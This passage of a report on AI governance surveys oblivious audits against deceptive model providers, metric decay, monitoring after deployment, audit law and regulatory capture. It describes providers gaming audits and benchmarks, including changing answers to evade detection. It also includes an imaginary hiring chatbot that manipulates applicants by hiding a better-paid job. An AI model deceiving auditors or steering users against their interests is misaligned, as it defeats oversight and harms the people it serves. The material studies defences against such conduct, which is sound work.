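An auditor can also tell the company which cases it might check but not which ones it will. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) designed such an audit in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. The company and the auditor agree on a large pool of cases, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random sample, using cryptography that keeps the company from learning which cases are in the sample.

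In their test on COMPAS data, the gap between racial groups was 16.4 percentage points. In an ordinary audit, the smaller group has 473 people, so changing one answer moves that group's rate by 1/473. To hide half the gap, the company would need to change about 0.082 × 473 = 39 of the 1,389 answers.

In the hidden audit, the company has to change answers throughout the pool of 2,778, where the smaller group has 947 people. It also has to aim for no gap, because a random sample might show a larger gap than the pool does. That takes about 0.164 × 947, or 156, changed answers.

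The auditor catches a company with check cases, whose real answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public version of the system. If the company changes m of n answers, the auditor has k check cases, and the company fails to recognize a share q of them, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

With 50 check cases and q = 0.8, the chance is 68% in the ordinary audit and 90% in the hidden one. With five check cases, it is 11% and 21%. In the hidden audit, the company has to change four times as many answers as in the ordinary one, but the pool is twice as large, so the share of false answers only doubles.

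Godinot and colleagues calculated these chances from their formulas and did not test the method on real companies. The method did badly when one group was small and the gap was slight. On a dataset of hateful posts, where the smallest group made up 8% of the pool, 50 check cases raised the chance of detection from 1.5% to 2.8%. The company also knows which cases are in the pool, so it could answer fairly on those cases and treat real users differently.

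Outside researchers studying agency could draw conversations at random from a company's records, so that the company cannot leave out the worst ones. The researchers would still need a valid way to rate the conversations and strong protection for users' privacy.

### Whether secrecy undermines accountability

Secrecy fits poorly in a system meant to hold companies accountable. A company cannot properly contest a fine based on a test it has never seen, and the public cannot judge whether the test measures fairness or something else. Officials could also use a secret test to favor one company over another. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes the issue as hard to resolve because publishing a metric makes it easier to game, but anyone who analyzes a system without knowing its metrics will understand it poorly. Computer security has long favored openness, but the paper identifies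 no good parallel in that field for a system that becomes less useful when people know how it works.

Part of the answer is to publish the criteria and keep only the test cases secret, as schools do with a syllabus and an exam paper. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should judge systems against standardized public criteria and publish at least some of the results. It warns that if nobody can see how auditors work, people will stop trusting them too and demand that somebody audit them. (All six researchers who wrote the paper are affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits.) Auditors could also release test cases they no longer need, so that others can check whether the cases were reasonable.

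Random sampling addresses more of the objection than private data does. In the design by Godinot and colleagues, the company sees the whole pool beforehand and can object to unrepresentative cases, so only the draw is secret. With the private data that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose, the company has to trust that the auditor's "correct" answers are right, and an auditor with bad data could accuse an honest company. A regulator that needs secrecy should therefore hide as little as possible and, where possible, hide only the draw from a known pool.

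### Floors instead of maximization

A metric is most likely to fail at extreme values, so a regulator can set a level for companies to reach and not reward them for exceeding it. Manheim expects salespeople with a fixed target to be less inclined to steal credit or pester customers than those whose bonus grows with every sale. For software that searches through many options, Thomas and Uminsky mention a related proposal, the *quantilizer*, which chooses at random among good options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. It scores lower on the metric, and it is safe only if its designers start from a reasonably safe range of options.

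A floor can also remove the incentive to level down, if it applies to each group's result rather than to the gap between groups. In the cancer example, suppose the rule required the tool to find at least 80 of 100 cancers in every group. The tool would have passed before the developers raised the cut-off for White patients, so the hospital would have had no reason to miss ten more cancers.

Floors can also cause problems. Soviet factory directors learned to fulfil 105% of the plan but never 125%, because a better result would have brought a higher target the next year. Manheim gives the example of limits on airline crews' working hours. Once airlines had to record duty hours, they tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may now be more tired than before the rule. A floor can also be too low. Some climate schemes lost their effect because countries that had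 met their targets had no reason to cut emissions further. The California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides, suggests that auditors' targets can change over time. But if regulators raise a floor whenever companies do well, companies will learn to hold back their results, as the Soviet directors did.

Minimum standards could help more than the other methods with agency and manipulation, because they don't always require a score. If a rule forbids a lender's chatbot from inventing deadlines, an inspector can check transcripts for violations without measuring anyone's autonomy. But such rules cover only the tactics that somebody has thought to forbid, so a company could obey all of them and still, like the airlines, operate as close to the limit as it can.

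## Institutions that check the metrics, and the case for relying on them less

Even a carefully designed metric needs somebody who will notice when it stops working and has the authority to replace it. Several institutional proposals therefore address who measures, who may change the measure, and who can object to the result. Others would make the law depend less on metrics.

### Reviewing the metric as well as the system

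*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that regulators should examine their own tests as continuously as they examine AI. It compares AI governance to the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a main mirror whose shape was off by about two microns. The mirror had passed its tests, but the testing instruments were miscalibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check. A second mirror approved by the same instruments would have had the same flaw.

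AI systems can adapt to a test unusually fast. To game a test, people have to study it, think of a trick and carry it out, and they often don't bother. But a developer can feed benchmark results straight into training, which then fits the model to the test without anyone planning it.

The usual response to a worn-out benchmark is to replace it with a harder one. Gasser and colleagues accept that this is necessary, but they also want regulators to ask why the old measure had seemed adequate, a practice the management theorist Chris Argyris called *double-loop learning*. Suppose an employer raises its impact ratio by discouraging women from applying. A regulator could repair the metric by counting applicants, but double-loop learning would also require it to ask why it had assumed that fairness begins when somebody applies.

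They call rules that build in this kind of questioning *reflexive oversight*. Their example is a platform that judges its AI by "user engagement" and ends up promoting divisive content. Engineers, independent researchers and affected users would meet regularly to discuss whom the platform is hurting, how to tell if it has failed, and who is entitled to object. The group could conclude that engagement is the wrong goal, which a team with an engagement target is unlikely to do.

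### Four signs of metric decay

*Metric decay* is the loss of information in a metric over time as those it measures adapt to it. Gasser and colleagues want regulators, auditors or standards bodies to watch for it permanently, and they list four warning signs. Each of them can also have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Nearly every system suddenly reaches the top score | The systems really improved |
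| The best systems' scores bunch together | Developers adopted the same good method |
| Scores rise but real-world outcomes do not improve | Something else made the outcomes worse |
| Test questions turn up in training data | The overlap was accidental and barely affected the score |

OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that it had inadvertently mixed parts of several benchmarks into the training data. According to Gasser and colleagues, such leaks made scores harder to interpret, because some gains came from real ability and others from familiarity with the questions.

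A mismatch between scores and real-world outcomes is probably the most useful sign that a metric has decayed, because it relies on evidence from outside the metric. Suppose hiring tools' average impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.95 in three years. Over the same period, researchers send employers pairs of applications identical except for a man's or a woman's name. If the gap in interview invitations shrinks from ten percentage points to three, the ratio is still tracking real outcomes. If the gap stays at ten points, the ratio has probably decayed. The comparison only works if researchers began sending applications before the ratio became a target.

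Gasser and colleagues also propose that every major evaluation framework carry an expiry date, after which its benchmarks become invalid unless they are revalidated. Critics normally have to show that a metric has failed before a regulator will drop it, but with an expiry date, the metric's defenders would have to show that it still works. New York City has a weaker version, in which a bias audit is good for only a year but the impact ratio that every audit uses never expires.

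Finally, they want several evaluators with different incentives. A vendor's own auditor may fear losing a client, while a group that represents job applicants has a reason to look for faults, so a good result is more credible if both accept it.

Gasser and colleagues consider decay inevitable under enough pressure, but a decayed metric can still be worth keeping. If every hiring tool passes a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, but they may all pass because the test exists. Similarly, in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign cases, the metric stops distinguishing between the top scorers while their average value keeps rising. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the scores still vary and what companies would do if the requirement disappeared.

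Their example of reflexivity in practice is the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, which provides for a plan that states in advance how a device may change after release and how the company will validate each change. The example is only partial because the plan, as they describe it, covers changes to the device but does not require the agency to check whether its own measures of safety still work. They acknowledge that existing institutions cannot yet do what they propose.

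### Monitoring after release

Comparing scores with outcomes requires data on how people use a system after its release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report from March, describes why these data are difficult to collect. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities.

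The report divides monitoring into six categories. Three are mainly technical: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, and whether it is secure. The other three are compliance with rules, human factors (how people and the system interact), and large-scale impacts, which include whether the system promotes "human flourishing".

Workshop participants named Goodhart's law as a major challenge, along with the *streetlight effect*, the tendency to search where data are easy to get instead of where the problem probably is. Human factors covered a wider range of difficulties than the other categories and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have relatively underexplored the subject. Participants asked how to monitor "dark design patterns" such as sycophancy, and the report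 identifies a lack of metrics for AI's benefits to people.

Some obstacles are mundane. Users tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. One participant said that field studies can wait months for approval even when they are exempt from the rules on human subjects. Other obstacles are matters of principle and harder to resolve. Detailed records of conversations help a monitor understand what happened, but they expose users' private lives. Incident databases record events, so they can miss harms spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single person notices them.

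The workshop comments show which problems practitioners raised, but not how common those problems are. Gasser and colleagues present the six categories as an example of using several metrics at once, but the categories mostly sort topics. The report finds that many of them still lack agreed metrics. It also leaves open who should monitor, how often, and who must fix any problems found.

### What an audit law should require

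Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for future laws, based on the difficulties they had with New York City's audits. Several would make audits easier to find and compare. Employers would submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them on one website. A new audit would get its own web address instead of replacing the old one. Each audit would be machine-readable and would state the tool's version, the date the employer first used the tool and the period the audit's data cover.

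Other recommendations concern the audit itself:

- Auditors should look for bias against more groups, including by age, disability and pregnancy.
- They should report gaps at every level of the scores, not just at the median, and explain where the data came from.
- They should report results for applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and show how far those applicants could change the impact ratio.
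- They should have enough access to run their own tests of the tool.
- They should follow published rules for deciding whether a tool passes.

Under the last two recommendations, a company would publish who reviewed the audit and how it decides what to change. It would also have to register a compliant audit with the agency before using the tool, and the agency would have to enforce this visibly. Registration would stop an employer from quietly using a tool that it knows needs an audit. It would do less about employers that decide the law does not cover their tool, since they would not register either.

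Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at minimum have *black-box access*, which lets them submit any input and see the output without seeing how the software works. An auditor could invent two applicants who differ in one respect and check whether the tool treats them differently. Black-box access protects trade secrets and can let auditors use the same test on different vendors' tools, but it cannot reveal what the developer intended.

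Gerchick and colleagues think that even all ten recommendations together would probably not be enough. An auditor who studies one tool at a time may miss how it interacts with other tools and with recruiters. Companies can also try different auditors until one gives the answer they want, which is known as "opinion shopping". Gerchick and colleagues mention licensing auditors as one safeguard.

### The power test

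All these recommendations apply after an institution has decided what its AI is for. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to examine that decision too. They warn of *bias laundering*, in which a political choice becomes a technical target, the system passes an audit against that target, and the choice is then presented to the public with the audit's authority. This can happen without anyone intending it. An auditor could have certified that the American health-care software predicted costs accurately without asking why a hospital would allocate care by cost.

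Their "power test" has four questions:

1. *Who defined the problem?* The audit names who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, including not using AI, and why each proxy represents the goal.
2. *Who controls the system?* It discloses who owns the data, the model and the computers, and whether a public body could change vendors without losing essential services.
3. *Who benefits, and who bears the errors?* A welfare office might save money with software that leaves claimants to spend weeks correcting its mistakes.
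4. *Who can contest the decision?* Affected people need access to the relevant information, a responsible human who can change the result, and a timely remedy.

Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before anyone uses it. People's accounts can reveal harms that no metric covers, such as a form that a disabled applicant cannot complete. But those who come forward may be unrepresentative, and people can't testify about harms they never saw. Rao and colleagues cite research that people may not report problems if reporting is burdensome or they don't know they can. Testimony is therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for estimating how often a problem occurs.

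Ragnedda and Ruiu anticipate the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others. They agree that auditors should not replace legislators or courts, but reply that a system's objective is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical specification only protects it from scrutiny. The reply is convincing, but the test has no pass mark, so a company could answer all four questions honestly, admit that applicants cannot contest its decisions, and carry on unless somebody else has the power to stop it.

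### A hiring tool that steers applicants

An imaginary case shows how the main approaches differ. A retailer has two kinds of job that need the same qualifications, one paying $25 an hour and the other $20. A chatbot takes applications from 500 men and 500 women, all qualified for both. The retailer has told the chatbot's vendor to fill its vacancies as cheaply as possible. The chatbot infers from what applicants write that 200 of the men and 200 of the women would accept lower pay. It tells them the $20 job is their best match and never mentions the other one.

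The retailer interviews 250 men and 245 women, so the impact ratio is 0.49/0.50 = 0.98. The chatbot steers equal numbers of men and women, so comparing the sexes more closely would not reveal the steering either. The applicants don't know there was a better job, so they see no reason to complain, though each one who takes the $20-an-hour job full time loses about $10,000 a year.

### More measurement, independently verified

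Esmer and Ozel propose standardized, independently verified tracking of harms in Knowledge at Wharton. One of the best arguments for it is that a count of harms means little without a measure of use. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* contrasts deepfakes with cars, for which regulators can calculate crashes per million miles. Suppose reports of harm from a chatbot double from 100 to 200 a year while its use grows from one million conversations to four million. The rate has halved, from 100 per million to 50, but anyone who sees only the reports will think the chatbot has become more dangerous.

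An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification could also become a trusted signal, as financial audits did, and allow a market in insurance for the most advanced AI. Insurers now have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. Measurement can begin before laws are perfect. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that voluntary standards, written in an open process with many kinds of participants, are the most promising "second-best" approach when practical constraints rule out the ideal one. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, say better tools for measuring AI safety are urgently needed.

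A verifier can detect the retailer's steering by measuring it. The verifier could show a random half of applicants a plain list of both jobs and let the other half use the chatbot. If 5% of the first group and 40% of the second apply for the $20 job, the chatbot caused the 35-percentage-point difference. With black-box access, the verifier could also invent applicants who sound more or less desperate for work and compare the advice the chatbot gives them.

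But somebody has to think of running this trial. A system that tracks known harms would probably miss the steering, because no applicant would report it. A regulator might also standardize a cheaper test, such as whether the chatbot mentions every vacancy. The vendor could pass this test by mentioning the $25 job once, at the end of a long conversation, after most people have decided.

### Measurement under constant revision

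Gasser and colleagues' approach has the advantage of not requiring anyone to foresee every harm. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser similarly argue in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) that nobody knows how AI will affect human decisions in the long run, or whether bias and false statements are the most important problems it causes. They conclude that the tools of regulation should be at least as tentative as its goals.

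In the retailer's case, the warning signs of decay might not help much, because the impact ratio still measures selection as well as it ever did, but it never covered steering. Ratios near 1 for most vendors might prompt a review, but a reviewer who looked only for decay would find the metric accurate.

A review that examines its own categories would do better. A participating labor union might point out that people with the same qualifications start on different pay. The reviewers could then ask how recruits came to apply for each job, and add a test for whether they were steered toward it.

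The main weakness is delay. If the retailer hires 100 of the applicants it steered and the next review is three years away, those workers will together lose about $3 million before it happens. Even then, the review depends on a participant suspecting a problem.

### Principles instead of performance

Andrea Dean of Georgetown Law argues against *performance-based AI governance*, in which regulators permit a system because it scores well on accuracy, fairness or robustness. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dean on Performance-Based AI Governance* (2026), she objects that the metrics quickly lose relevance, make questions about values look technical, and shift power from democratic institutions to industry.

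Dean's case studies include bans on police use of facial recognition. A ban justified by the software's mistakes loses that justification once the software becomes accurate. But if the objection is that the police should not be able to identify everyone at a protest, better accuracy makes the problem worse.

Dean's first alternative is to base rules on durable principles, values and rights, and the second is to look at technical features that stay constant as AI changes. Dean also proposes *AI Independence*, a requirement that important systems not rely on AI. The idea comes from voting, where a system is "software-independent" if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots can provide this because officials can recount them by hand.

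This approach works best in the retailer's case. A rule could forbid a hiring tool from hiding a suitable job from an applicant in order to pay them less. That would prohibit the steering from the first day, whatever the impact ratio. AI Independence could require the retailer to publish all its vacancies and accept applications made without the chatbot. Applicants could then check the chatbot's advice against the full list, much as officials can check a voting machine against the ballots, although some applicants would still follow the advice without checking.

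Enforcing the principle would be harder. Every recommendation leaves something out, and a chatbot that suggests the job nearest an applicant's home is also steering. Whether steering is wrong depends partly on whose interests it serves. An inspector would want to see the retailer's instruction to the vendor, which the power test's first question should bring out, and the results of a trial like the one described above. The inspector would know from the principle what to look for, but would still need measurement to show that it happened.

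Principles work less well when the problem is a hidden difference between groups. If a screening tool rejected qualified women, the employer could still believe they were obeying a law against discrimination. To find out, someone would have to count how many men and women the tool selected.

### Cost

Participants in NIST's workshops warned that companies may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, particularly if people have to check the results. Ragnedda and Ruiu would limit the cost of their test by adding it to existing assessments and reserving it for systems that affect areas such as employment, health, welfare or policing. Standard templates would help smaller organizations. Constantly revising a metric adds to the cost, because every company has to adapt to each change. Principles may look cheaper because much of the cost moves to inspectors and courts, which have to investigate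 individual cases.

### Capture of the people who check

An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. Cen and Alur call such auditors *external* and distinguish them from *third-party* auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom the company does not hire. By this definition, New York's supposedly independent auditors are external. The United States and Britain have agencies that oversee financial auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms and does not let the same auditor continue for more than ten years in a row. Ragnedda and Ruiu also propose that regulators approve auditors and require them to disclose their financial relationships.

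The same problem arises for the bodies that write the tests. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks in September about an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) warns of a "democratic deficit" when companies supply the technical standards, because private actors then make decisions about values. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) The paper proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. Companies might then shop for the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on a government willing to withdraw licenses.

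Governments can also capture a regulator. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Evaluators with different incentives help guard against capture by companies and by governments, as long as the same company or official does not appoint them all.

### Legal uncertainty

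A company that designs a product around one metric will object if the metric expires two years later. *Leashes Not Guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes the opposite approach, in which "guardrail" rules keep technology within predetermined standards. Guardrails are easier to plan for than expiring metrics, but they can lock in a bad measure.

Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by publishing a timetable for reviews and giving companies time to adapt. An op-ed in Fortune (2026) calls for *safe harbors*, which would protect companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly. With expiry dates, a metric might also lapse before its replacement is ready, and Europe's late technical standards show that this could easily happen. To avoid a gap, a regulator could keep using the old metric to trigger investigations but stop accepting a good score as proof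 of compliance.

Broad principles also leave companies uncertain, because a company may not know whether a practice is illegal until a court decides. Even a duty to report can be unclear. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that this duty depends on the definition of a serious incident.

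### Discretion can hide bias too

If officials judge each case on principle, they may judge some people more harshly than others, as the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment did. A published threshold at least applies to everyone in the same way.

Using a metric also involves discretion, because someone has to choose the metric, the groups to compare and the threshold. A sensible safeguard for both these choices and decisions in individual cases is to record the reasons and then count the results. If an agency forgives 60% of violations by large companies and 20% of similar violations by small ones, it should have to explain the difference. Reviewers can then use the rates to question how the agency exercises discretion, without using them to decide individual cases.

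### What is already in force

Parts of most of these proposals already exist, but usually for a different purpose or in a weaker form. Cen and Alur list a Canadian directive that requires federal institutions to assess the impact of automated decision systems and review the assessments on a schedule. Ragnedda and Ruiu cite a British standard under which public bodies publish who owns an algorithmic tool, why they use it and what risks it carries.

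| Proposal | Closest existing practice | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | New York's audits lapse after a year, and Canada schedules reviews of its assessments | Metrics that lapse unless somebody revalidates them |
| Monitoring after release | The AI Act requires incident reports on the most powerful models | Agreed methods for monitoring effects on people |
| Public register of audits | The US government runs a clearinghouse for other kinds of audit | A complete register of New York's hiring audits |
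| Varied evaluators | The EU limits how long one auditor can check a large platform | Evaluators with different incentives who review the metric itself |
| Power test | Britain's transparency standard covers some of the questions | One audit that asks all four and gives affected people a say in the objective |
| Rules based on principle | The AI Act bans harmful manipulation | AI Independence as a general legal requirement |

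The American standards body was also still a proposal in the summer of 2026. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration would soon agree on one, and argued that its effectiveness would depend on design choices not yet made.

In Europe, the AI Act also calls for monitoring of high-risk systems after sale, but the EU has postponed the Act's main requirements for these systems. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest using the extra time to improve the fundamental rights impact assessment, which encourages the participation of affected groups only "where appropriate". They would make participation mandatory for important public uses and add questions about who benefits, how far the institution depends on its vendor, and what would happen without AI.
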